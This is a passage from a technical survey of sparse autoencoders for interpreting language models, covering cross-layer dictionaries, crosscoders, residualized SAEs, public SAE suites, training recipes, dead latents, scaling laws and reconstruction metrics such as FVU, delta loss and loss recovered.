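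The simplest response is to share one dictionary across layers. Lawson and colleagues trained a single TopK SAE on the residual streams of all the layers of a model, treating the vector from each layer as a separate training example. They measured the error in each vector relative to the variance, because the longer vectors of later layers would otherwise have dominated training. The shared SAE reconstructed the vectors about as well as separate SAEs did. Training it took about as much computation as training a separate SAE for every layer on the same text, but it left only one dictionary to interpret.

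"Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs" describes a single autoencoder trained on the residual streams of all layers. On a single token, most of its latents were active at only one layer, and this layer varied from token to token. This was unexpected, since a latent for a feature carried along by the stream would switch on at some layer and stay on. The streams of adjacent layers are also similar, and more so in larger models.

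Lawson and colleagues measured how a latent's activity is spread across layers by treating the layer number as a random variable, weighted by how strongly the latent fires at each layer. If a latent fires only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half, the variance of its layer number is 9 over all its tokens but 0 on any single token. Latents in Pythia models were fairly close to this pattern. The average latent's variance over all its tokens was 54–88% of the variance for all latents together, but its variance on a single token was only about 1–10% of its variance over all its tokens.

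One explanation is that a feature's direction changes from layer to layer, so that a different latent fits it at each one. To test this, Lawson and colleagues used linear maps from earlier research to translate every layer's vectors into the final layer's coordinates. A latent's activity on a single token then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained.

The training set-up could also be partly responsible. The SAE rescales its inputs to a standard variance and keeps only 32 latents per vector. If later layers add large new contributions, a feature whose strength stays the same becomes smaller relative to the rest and may drop out of the top 32. The result shows that a shared dictionary isn't enough to track features across layers, but it doesn't prove that the features themselves last for only one layer.

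### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder allows one latent to have a different direction in each layer. It reconstructs the activation vectors of several layers from a single set of latent activations. McDougall and colleagues use a version that they call weakly causal, in which each latent $i$ reads only one layer $s_i$ and helps to reconstruct that layer and later ones:

$$f_i=\sigma\big(w_i\cdot x^{(s_i)}+b_i\big),\qquad \hat x^{(\ell)}=b^{(\ell)}+\sum_{i:\,s_i\le\ell} f_i\,d_i^{(\ell)}.$$

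The latent for French could read layer 2 and have one decoder direction for layer 2, a slightly rotated one for layer 8 and another for layer 12, and it would still count as one latent. No latent reads a later layer than those it reconstructs, so the crosscoder can't use the result of a computation to reconstruct that computation's inputs.

Lawson and colleagues first tried an SAE on the concatenated vectors of all layers but abandoned it. With one set of activations for the whole model, they could not see how a latent's activity changed from layer to layer. They also doubted that a single code could suit both early layers, which mostly represent the token and its position, and late layers, which represent more of the context. The weakly causal design partly addresses this doubt, because new latents can start at each layer. It still does not show how a latent's activity changes across layers,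 because the relative size of a latent's contribution to each layer is the same on every token.

Cross-layer transcoders apply the idea to MLP outputs. Each latent reads the residual stream before one MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and later ones. If layers 4, 5 and 6 each write a third of a feature, a single latent can account for all three contributions. This addresses cross-layer superposition more directly than an SAE trained on the residual stream does, because the transcoder's latents also account for what later layers add.

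The number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, because each layer it reads from needs a set of decoder directions for itself and for every later layer. A model with 62 layers needs 1,953 sets, compared with 62 for separate transcoders. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, and crosscoders on only four layers of each model.

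To save time, McDougall and colleagues started the multi-layer models from trained single-layer ones. Simply combining latents from different layers produced many latents for roughly the same concept, so they went through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, excluded the most similar latents in later layers. The crosscoder's decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values during training. They take this as a sign that single-layer latents closely approximate what a crosscoder needs, although training may also have just stayed near where it began.

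Cross-layer transcoders can make explanations shorter. McDougall and colleagues traced which latents influenced a prediction by Gemma 3 1B, and needed fewer latents from a cross-layer transcoder than from single-layer ones to account for any given share of the influence. They report that this agrees with Anthropic's earlier results. But a shorter explanation isn't necessarily more accurate. If three layers each compute part of a feature for different reasons, representing the feature with a single latent hides those differences.

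### Subtracting what the earlier layer predicts

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, keep a separate SAE for each layer but remove the predictable content before training it. For two chosen layers, they fit an affine map, which is a matrix $A$ plus a constant vector $c$, to predict the later stream from the earlier one. The later SAE is trained only on the remainder:

$$r = x^{\text{later}}-\big(A\,x^{\text{earlier}}+c\big).$$

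A Residualized SAE reconstructs the later stream by applying the map to the reconstruction of the earlier stream and adding the SAE's output.

This shifts the latents towards representing what the model has written to the stream since the last chosen layer, rather than everything the stream contains. Suppose the earlier stream contains $su$, where the strength $s$ varies from token to token, and the layers in between add $tv$, where $t$ is unrelated to $s$. The map predicts $su$, so the remainder varies only along $v$ and the later SAE no longer needs a latent for $u$.

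However, the map removes everything it can predict, even if a layer added it rather than the stream carrying it forward. If the layers in between always add $v$ at 1.5 times the strength of $u$, the map predicts $v$ too and the remainder is zero, even though $v$ is new. A Residualized SAE can therefore miss something that a layer wrote.

Poduval and colleagues compared Residualized and ordinary SAEs, each with 65,536 latents, on four layers of Pythia-1.4B. The Residualized SAEs explained less of the variance in the residual stream (78–86%, compared with 82–90%), but their decoder directions were less alike. When reconstructions replaced the original vectors at all four layers and each SAE received its input from the unmodified model, the Residualized SAEs degraded predictions less at every sparsity level. When each SAE instead received input altered by the earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs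 did better with the fewest active latents, and Residualized SAEs did better with 160 and 320.

In Gemma 2 9B, the Residualized SAEs did better in both conditions. With altered inputs, they raised the prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09, depending on the spacing of the layers, while ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.59 to 2.37. This is a large improvement, but even a rise of 0.74 more than halves the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token.

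The comparison also favours Residualized SAEs because their reconstruction of the fourth layer uses the active latents of all four SAEs and three dense matrices, while an ordinary SAE uses only its own latents. Both methods have the same total number of active latents across the four layers, so the comparison is fair for someone who replaces all four layers, but less fair as a measure of how sparsely one can describe a single layer.

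Residualized latents were better inputs for simple classifiers. With five latents from the sparsest SAEs, accuracy in Pythia was 87.9%, compared with 84.9% for ordinary SAEs. Residualized latents were usually worse when Poduval and colleagues switched latents off to remove a misleading cue from a classifier, especially when they did so in all four layers at once. Removing a concept may require latents for content carried from earlier layers, and residualization takes that content out.

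### Sites in practice

Most researchers use SAEs that others have trained, so the public collections largely determine which sites they study. In the table, K stands for 1,024 latents and M for about a million.

| Suite | Models | Sites | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | GPT-2 Small | Residual stream | All 12 | 24K |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output; only the residual stream in 27B | All in 2B and 9B; three in 27B | 16K and 64K (2B) or 16K and 128K (9B) at every site; 128K (27B); up to 1M in selected residual streams |
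| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output | All 32 | 32K and 128K |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output | All | 16K and 256K at every site; up to 1M in the residual stream at four depths |
| *Qwen-Scope* (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | All | 32K to 128K |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output; only the residual stream in 8B | All in 1.7B and 4B; layers 0 to 8 in 8B | 16K and 64K (1.7B), 16K (4B), 64K (8B) |

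Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 also include transcoders for every layer, and Gemma Scope has them for the 2B model. The residual stream is the only site that all six suites cover, and in both Gemma suites, only residual-stream SAEs come in the largest widths. The residual stream suits the Qwen team's intended uses for *Qwen-Scope*, such as suppressing a latent for Chinese when a model mixes Chinese into an English answer. It doesn't matter for this purpose which layer wrote the feature. McDougall and colleagues recommend the SAEs with 64K or 256K latents at the four selected depths for most work with Gemma Scope 2, and suggest the full set of layers for tracing circuits.

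Attention outputs are the third common site. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end, before the final linear map mixes them. Each decoder direction divides into one piece per head, and the lengths of the pieces indicate which heads write the latent. Some latents help the model continue a repeated phrase. For example, one fires on a word that came before "board" earlier in the text and raises the score of "board" as the next token. Others track context, such as whether the sentence is a question or the text is about pets. The two Gemma suites use the same site, but He and colleagues train on the output after the final map, where a decoder direction does not divide into one piece per head.

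## Preparing the data and running the training

After choosing a site and a way to limit the number of active latents, researchers run the transformer over a large body of text, with its weights frozen, and record the activation vector at that site for each token. The SAE may need billions of these vectors for training, and a poor training set-up can leave most of its latents permanently inactive.

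### Collecting activation vectors

Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer transformer over 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. They kept the vectors of 250 tokens from each passage, which gave them 10 billion vectors, and trained on just over 8 billion of these. They never used a vector twice, which they found important for the best results. More data also made the latents seem sharper and easier to interpret. Keeping only some of the tokens from each passage makes the data more varied, and in their experience, keeping too many led to more dead latents.

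Leaving out certain tokens also helps. Lieberum and colleagues skip the markers for the start and end of a text and the padding that fills short sequences. Some of these markers have very long activation vectors. If a vector is ten times as long as the others and has the same relative error, its squared error is 100 times as large, so a few such tokens could dominate training.

The next step is to shuffle the vectors. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a batch taken from a single document would adjust the SAE mainly to that document's subject. Lieberum and colleagues shuffle vectors in groups of about a million. They suspect that a perfect shuffle would not help much more, but did not test this. Bloom describes a lighter method in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. A buffer holds about 500,000 vectors, and the program refills and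 reshuffles it whenever training has used half of them.

A buffer avoids storing the whole dataset. For one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion vectors take up about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues instead stored their vectors, about 20 pebibytes in total, so that they could train several SAEs with different sparsity penalties on the same data. They calculate that storing the vectors for 10 to 100 days usually costs less than a tenth as much as running the transformer again. Training a single SAE can require reading more than a gibibyte of stored vectors per second.

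### Rescaling and undoing it

The typical length of an activation vector can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so the same $\lambda$ has much more effect at some than at others. Lieberum and colleagues therefore divide all the vectors from a site by one constant $C$, chosen so that the scaled vectors have an average squared length of 1. The same $\lambda$, learning rate and JumpReLU bandwidth then transfer more reliably between sites.

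Templeton and colleagues also use a single constant, but set the average squared length to the number of dimensions in the residual stream instead of 1, so values of $\lambda$ from the two set-ups are not comparable. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, their scaling would make the vectors about 45 times as long, which makes the squared error 2,048 times as large but the L1 penalty only 45 times as large. Their $\lambda$ of 5 would correspond to about 0.11 with an average squared length of 1.

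Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector's entries and then scale the vector to length one, so that every token has the same weight in training. They believe that one of the main effects is to reduce the influence of the first tokens in a text.

Dividing by a single constant has the advantage that one can build it into the finished SAE. Suppose that the SAE was trained on $x = x_{\text{raw}}/C$ and subtracted the decoder bias $b_d$ before encoding. Replace its biases and thresholds with

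$$b_e' = C\,(b_e - W_e b_d),\qquad b_d' = C\,b_d,\qquad \theta' = C\,\theta,$$

and leave both matrices as they are. The SAE now works directly on raw vectors:

$$f' = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta'}(W_e x_{\text{raw}} + b_e'),\qquad \hat{x}_{\text{raw}} = W_d f' + b_d'.$$

Every latent fires on the same tokens as before, but $C$ times as strongly. If $C$ is 50, an activation of 0.2 with a threshold of 0.1 becomes an activation of 10 with a threshold of 5. Users can then apply the SAE without knowing how its makers scaled the data.

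### Two recipes

The recipes of Bricken and colleagues and of McDougall and colleagues show how practice changed between 2023 and 2025.

| Setting | Bricken and colleagues | McDougall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | One layer, 512 MLP neurons | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B parameters |
| Activation function and penalty | ReLU, L1 | JumpReLU, quadratic penalty around a target L0 |
| Vectors per batch | 8,192 | 4,096 |
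| Learning rate | Chosen by comparing several runs | $7\times10^{-5}$, after a warm-up of 1,000 steps |
| Sparsity penalty | Constant | Rises from zero over 50,000 steps |
| Encoder at the start | Random | Transpose of the decoder |
| Decoder bias at the start | Geometric median of the data | Zero |

Bricken and colleagues trained for 1 million steps of 8,192 vectors each, or about 8 billion vectors in total. McDougall and colleagues largely kept the methods of the first Gemma Scope release, which used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with 16K latents, 16 billion for those with 1 million latents, and 8 billion for the rest.

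The most important differences are in how training starts. With a random encoder, each latent initially detects one direction and adds an unrelated one to the reconstruction. If the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, each latent detects the direction it adds, so it contributes usefully from the first step. The two sets of weights can then diverge during training. This initialization substantially reduced reconstruction error in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

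The sparsity penalty rises slowly so that latents have time to learn useful directions before it pushes them towards zero. McDougall and colleagues' SAEs processed about 205 million vectors before the penalty reached full strength. The first Gemma Scope used a shorter warm-up of 10,000 steps, and He and colleagues used 2,000 steps with larger batches, or about 41 million vectors.

Batch size seems to matter less. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 to spread the work over many processors, and found that SAEs trained to convergence reached about the same error with different batch sizes, as long as the other settings were right. Some SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* go through a short final phase that trains them on the transformer's predictions as well as on reconstruction.

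### How latents die

A dead latent gets no gradient from the loss, because it adds nothing to the reconstruction while it is off, and a small change to its encoder row would still leave it off. Training therefore can't revive the latent by updating its own weights.

Wide dictionaries are especially prone to dead latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on any of 10 million tokens. In their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of latents were dead at a width of 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. The largest SAE had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones, and its dead latents still used computation.

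Bricken and colleagues list several conditions that lead to more dead latents, including a high learning rate, small batches, repeated data and very long training. In an update from early 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team said the L1 penalty makes latents die before they learn a useful direction, and described this as a constant struggle.

The count of dead latents can also be misleading. Many of the latents in Bricken and colleagues' SAEs fired on only about one token in 10 million. These were not strictly dead, but almost none were interpretable. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, describes a similar problem in BatchTopK SAEs with a low L0. Some latents fired so rarely that training treated them as dead, and a remedy for dead latents did not fix them.

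Another cause of dead latents is present before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the input to a latent's activation function into a constant part and a part that varies with the token:

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu),$$

where $w$ is the encoder row and $\mu$ is the mean activation vector. Suppose one coordinate of the vector is always about 1,000 and the others vary with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of $+0.01$ on that coordinate gets a constant $+10$ and fires on every token. A latent with a weight of $-0.01$ gets $-10$ and never fires.

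Simon and colleagues measure the problem with $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. For a randomly initialised ReLU encoder and a sample of 100,000 vectors, they derive the expected share of dead latents as

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The share is about one in 100,000 when $\gamma$ is 1 and 42% when $\gamma$ is 20. It cannot exceed one half, because about half of all random encoder rows have a positive overlap with the mean. With TopK, a latent also has to beat the others. If 64 of 8,192 latents can be active, the corresponding formula gives about 99% dead at a $\gamma$ of 20.

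The formula assumes normally distributed data, but $\gamma$ also predicted well which real layers would have more dead latents at the start of training. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation was 0.82 for latents that ReLU kept at zero and 0.89 for latents that TopK never selected.

A large mean matters most outside language models. With the same set-up, almost no latents were dead in an SAE trained on GPT-2, but 72% were dead in one trained on AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents on a middle layer of every language model they tested. A large mean is therefore probably not the main reason that very wide SAEs for language models have dead latents, though nobody has published $\gamma$ for Claude 3 Sonnet.

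### Bringing latents back

Bricken and colleagues' remedy was to restart dead latents during training, which they call resampling. It has six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random set of 819,200 activation vectors.
3. Give each vector a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
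4. For each dead latent, draw a vector with these probabilities, scale it to length one and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Use the same vector as the latent's encoder row, scaled to 20% of the average length of the live latents' encoder rows, and set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's running averages for every weight and bias that changed.

Resampling draws vectors with probability proportional to the square of their loss, so the new latents start where the SAE does worst. Their encoder rows are short, so they fire weakly at first and disturb the rest of the SAE less. Resampling worked better than doing nothing or giving dead latents new random weights, but it still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

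Anthropic then introduced ghost gradients, an extra loss term that pushes dead latents towards the part of the input that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Bloom made several changes, including adding ghost gradients, after which the time to train an SAE for GPT-2 Small fell from 20 hours to 3 and very few latents were dead. However, a reader then found a bug in the ghost gradient code, and Bloom had also halved the number of latents, which alone could reduce the share of dead ones. It is therefore unclear how much ghost gradients helped.

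Gao and colleagues developed a similar method, an auxiliary loss called AuxK. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the SAE's reconstruction error on a token. From the latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, AuxK takes the ones with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses their decoder directions to form an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the error. The full loss is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2,$$

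where $\alpha$ is usually $1/32$. The dead latents now receive a gradient and learn to describe what the live ones miss. This adds only about 10% to the cost of training. Without any remedy, up to 90% of latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests. With the auxiliary loss and the encoder initialised as the decoder's transpose, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. This is far below Templeton and colleagues' 65% at 34 million, although the two SAEs also differ in width, activation function and transformer.

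The auxiliary loss also works on other kinds of vectors. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on Google's Gemini text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector. At 64 active latents per passage, the auxiliary loss reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38. At 128, it reduced the average from 1,296 to 184.

However, the auxiliary loss does little to revive latents that died because the inputs have a large mean. It applies a ReLU to the dead latents' pre-activations, so latents with negative pre-activations still receive no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that these latents recover only as the SAE's bias learns the mean, which is slow when the mean is large. On artificial data with a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

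To solve this, they set the decoder bias to the centre of the data before training starts. The encoder subtracts this bias from its input, which removes the constant term. They usually use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023. In a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, 25% with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with the centred bias. An SAE with 2,048 latents and a centred bias captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 latents and no centring captured 73.

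Centring changed little for GPT-2 and Pythia, whose $\gamma$ is low. Starting the bias at zero, as McDougall and colleagues do, may therefore be harmless in many language models. But centring takes almost no extra compute, so there is little reason to leave it out. Anthropic's January 2025 training recipe sets the encoder biases so that each latent starts with a chosen firing rate, which also compensates for the mean.

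### Choosing the width and length of training

The compute needed to train an SAE on a given site is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. A researcher with a fixed amount of compute can train a wide SAE briefly or a narrower one for longer. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small runs, help find the best balance.

Templeton and colleagues varied the number of latents and training steps across many SAEs and compared their loss, which was the squared error plus an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 5$. For the best combination at each compute budget, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. As the budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps, and the best learning rate fell. The researchers used these trends to choose the number of steps for the SAE with 34 million latents.

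This method finds the dictionary with the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, which isn't necessarily the most useful one. The large share of dead latents in the 34-million-latent SAE is one sign of this. Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, a short companion note from Anthropic, that the connection between loss and usefulness is imperfect and may break down in very large SAEs.

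Gao and colleagues also argue that a lower loss directly improves a language model, which is trained for its predictions, but not necessarily an SAE, which is trained for its latents. A wider SAE can reconstruct better simply because it has more directions to choose from. The researchers therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped falling. The number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 Small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, an SAE with 16 times as many latents needs about 6 times as many tokens and 97 times as much computation.

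This trend can't continue forever, because at some width latents would have too few examples to learn from. If the number of active latents per token stays the same, the average latent in the wider SAE is active on only about 38% as many training tokens as the average latent in the narrower one.

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for the error at convergence, measured relative to the error of always predicting the mean activation vector:

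$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}.$$

With 32 active latents per token, widening the SAE from 8,192 to 131,072 latents lowers the predicted error from about 0.54 to 0.42. The second term does not depend on $n$ and is about 0.20, so the predicted error with 32 active latents cannot fall below that, however wide the SAE is. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activation vectors may contain noise or other structure that a sparse sum of directions does not capture. They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error.

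### Counting parameters and tokens

He and colleagues trained SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, the encoder and decoder each have $65{,}536\times2{,}048\approx134$ million weights. The biases and thresholds add about 0.13 million parameters, for a total of 268.6 million. One SAE of this width at each of the three sites in all 28 layers brings the total to 22.6 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as the model has.

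The training text is 90% of a sample of 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. With batches of 20,480 tokens, one pass over these 9 billion tokens takes about 440,000 steps. If 80 latents are active on each token, the average latent is active on about 11 million tokens. Storing the vectors of one site at 32-bit precision would take about 67 tebibytes.

By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this SAE needs about $1.5\times10^{19}$ operations. Running the transformer takes about two per parameter per token, or $3\times10^{19}$ in total. Producing the vectors takes about twice as much computation as training one SAE on them, so training several SAEs on the same vectors saves computation.

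*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports that training a wider SAE at layer 27 of the same model, with 64 times as many latents as dimensions, took 29 hours on four A100 GPUs, or 116 GPU-hours. Training with the same expansion factor and text took 352 GPU-hours for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although that model is smaller. Training time evidently depends heavily on the hardware setup and software.

Efficient software matters even more for very wide SAEs. Because so few latents are active on each token, only the encoder's first multiplication has to use the whole dictionary. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the inactive latents everywhere else, which in theory makes training up to six times as fast. They split their largest SAE into 512 parts and trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, but lacked the resources to train it to convergence. McDougall and colleagues adapted this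 approach to SAE variants that cover several layers.

### What the training text contributes

An SAE can learn a latent for a feature only if the feature appears often enough in the training text. A feature present on one token in 10 million would appear about 900 times in He and colleagues' 9 billion tokens, and a latent for it would barely reduce the average error. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer features as they widened their SAEs, so even their one-layer transformer had more features than their SAEs covered.

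The mix of languages and subjects also matters. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced activation vectors with their SAEs' reconstructions, the transformer's predictions worsened least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. Passage length may matter as well. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens, so their training data contained no vectors from tokens with a longer context.

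Most SAE training uses web pages and similar documents, but chat models mainly process conversations. Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which has learned only to continue text. To get an SAE for the chat model, one could use the base model's SAE unchanged, continue training it on conversations, or train a new one.

Lieberum and colleagues tested SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B on 1,024 responses from the chat version. These SAEs harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but the difference in reconstruction error was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, an SAE from the base model could miss features specific to chat without much effect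 on the average prediction.

For the chat model's SAEs in this comparison, Lieberum and colleagues also used ordinary documents rather than real conversations, but added the markers that surround a user's message and the model's reply. SAEs trained on real conversations might have had a larger advantage.

McDougall and colleagues chose the second option for Gemma 3. They took user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, had the chat models write responses, and continued training the base models' SAEs on activation vectors from these conversations. This was faster than starting again, and it allows direct comparison of the latents with those of the base model. It is a sensible compromise, since Lieberum and colleagues' results show that the existing dictionary already works well on chat models, and the extra training can adapt it to what is new. But an SAE trained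 this way may keep old latents where one trained from scratch would have found better ones.

He and colleagues trained new SAEs on activation vectors from chat models, but the models were processing educational web pages, which presumably contain few refusals of harmful requests. They still found latents that made the models refuse when strengthened. An SAE can therefore learn a direction that controls a behaviour even when the training text contains few examples of it, perhaps because related features also occur in ordinary text.

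## Measuring the reconstruction

A trained SAE never reproduces its inputs exactly. Researchers therefore report how many latents it uses, how much of the activation vectors it misses, and how much worse the transformer predicts text without the missing part. These measures are easy to compute, but readers can easily misinterpret them, especially when comparing SAEs trained at different sites.

### Sparsity and squared error

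For activation vectors $x$ with mean $\bar{x}$, latent activations $f(x)$ and reconstructions $\hat{x}$, the first two measures are

$$L_0=\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|_0,\qquad \mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the mean vector. If the SAE's average squared error is 10 and the error from guessing the mean is 50, the FVU is 0.2. Some papers report the same result as 80% of variance explained.

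Neither number means much without the other. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of both, based on the total information in the autoencoder and the data. This measure didn't generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and SAEs with hundreds of active latents could score better than much sparser ones.

FVU also gives errors in all directions of the activation space equal weight. Suppose that the vectors have a total variance of 100, and that a direction with a variance of 1 determines whether the model answers in French. An SAE that misses this direction raises the FVU by only 0.01, but a model running on the reconstruction may answer in the wrong language.

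### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

To find out how much the errors matter, researchers splice the SAE into the transformer. For an SAE on the MLP output of layer 12, they run the model normally up to that point, pass each token's MLP output $m$ through the SAE, and add the reconstruction $\hat{m}$ to the residual stream in place of $m$. The later layers then run on the altered stream. A residual-stream SAE's reconstruction replaces the whole stream, so everything the earlier layers wrote has to pass through the SAE.

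Delta loss is the resulting rise in the model's average prediction loss:

$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}_{\text{spliced}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}.$$

Delta loss is in nats because the loss uses natural logarithms. At a delta loss of 0.1 nats, the probability of the correct next token typically falls by about 10%. Lieberum and colleagues measure delta loss on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens and exclude the special tokens from the average.

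Delta loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, so it can miss other changes. Suppose that the original model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and that the spliced model gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. If the first token is correct, delta loss is zero, although the model's favourite has changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions $p$ and $q$:

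$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

In this example it is 1.17 nats. Averaged over many tokens, delta loss and KL divergence tend to agree, and they would be equal if the original model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of the next tokens.

Squared error is a good guide to KL divergence and delta loss in some comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that it followed a clean power law with each of them when they kept L0 fixed and changed only the width of the SAE. The relationship could break down when they changed the number of active latents after training. Their TopK SAEs also improved on earlier methods more in prediction loss than in squared error, so squared error is less reliable for comparing different kinds of SAE. None of these measures shows whether the SAE has found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four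 SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

### Loss recovered

A raw delta loss is hard to judge. Is 0.1 nats a lot? Many papers answer by comparing it with the damage from deleting the site altogether, usually by setting its activation vectors to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{spliced}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{deleted}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}}.$$

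A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does as much harm as deletion scores 0%.

Bricken and colleagues used this measure for the MLP hidden activations of their one-layer transformer. Their SAE with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, so replacing the activations with its reconstructions raised the loss 21% as much as deleting the MLP did. An SAE with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They advise taking both figures "with a significant grain of salt". They expect each further percentage point to take more latents than the last, because of a long tail of rare features. Some latents may also respond to several unrelated things when weakly active, and not all are clearly interpretable, so the 79% does not measure how much of the MLP is understood.

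They still think the number measures something real, because individual latents, such as the one for Arabic script, affect predictions as their descriptions suggest. A stricter test would replace each latent's activations with values that a language model predicts from its description. They estimated that a simple version of this test with 100,000 latents would cost \$12,500 to \$25,000 at 2023 prices for a single 4,096-token passage.

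Loss recovered is especially misleading when comparing SAEs at different sites. Suppose one SAE reconstructs an MLP's output, another reconstructs the residual stream, and each raises the loss by 0.1 nats. If deleting the MLP's output raises the loss by 0.5 nats, the first SAE recovers $1-0.1/0.5=80\%$ of the loss. Deleting the residual stream erases everything the model has computed so far, so it might raise the loss by 8 nats, and the second SAE then recovers $1-0.1/8=98.75\%$. The second SAE scores much higher although both raise the loss equally, and it would have to raise the loss by 1.6 nats to score 80%.

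The score also depends on how one deletes the site. Setting the vectors to zero removes their mean as well as their variation, and later layers may rely on that mean. Replacing each vector with the mean is often less harmful, which gives the same SAE a lower score.

Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced one, which gives a better sense of scale. For example, a difference of 0.3 nats roughly separates Pythia-410M from Pythia-2.8B, which has almost seven times as many parameters. In the example above, an SAE in the residual stream could increase the loss by that much and still recover over 96% of the loss. But this measure requires knowing how loss falls with training compute for similar models. For comparing SAEs on the same model and text, delta loss in nats is simpler and needs no baseline.

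### Comparing sites

Lieberum and colleagues found that delta loss in the Gemma 2 models was consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, while FVU was roughly the same at all three sites. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3.

The same FVU can increase the loss by different amounts at different sites because it is a fraction of each site's variance. Suppose the residual stream has a variance of 100 and one MLP's output has a variance of 4. With an FVU of 0.2 at both sites, the SAE on the stream leaves an average squared error of 20, while the SAE on the MLP output adds an error of only 0.8 to the same stream. The residual stream's higher delta loss therefore doesn't show that the stream is harder to describe with a few directions.

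He and colleagues seem to have found something different in Qwen3. In both the 1.7-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter models, their SAEs on the residual stream and MLP outputs recovered the model's performance better than those on attention outputs. They call their measure "delta LM loss", as Lieberum and colleagues do, but describe it as the extent to which the spliced model recovers its original performance, so a higher value is better. They don't give a formula or name a baseline.

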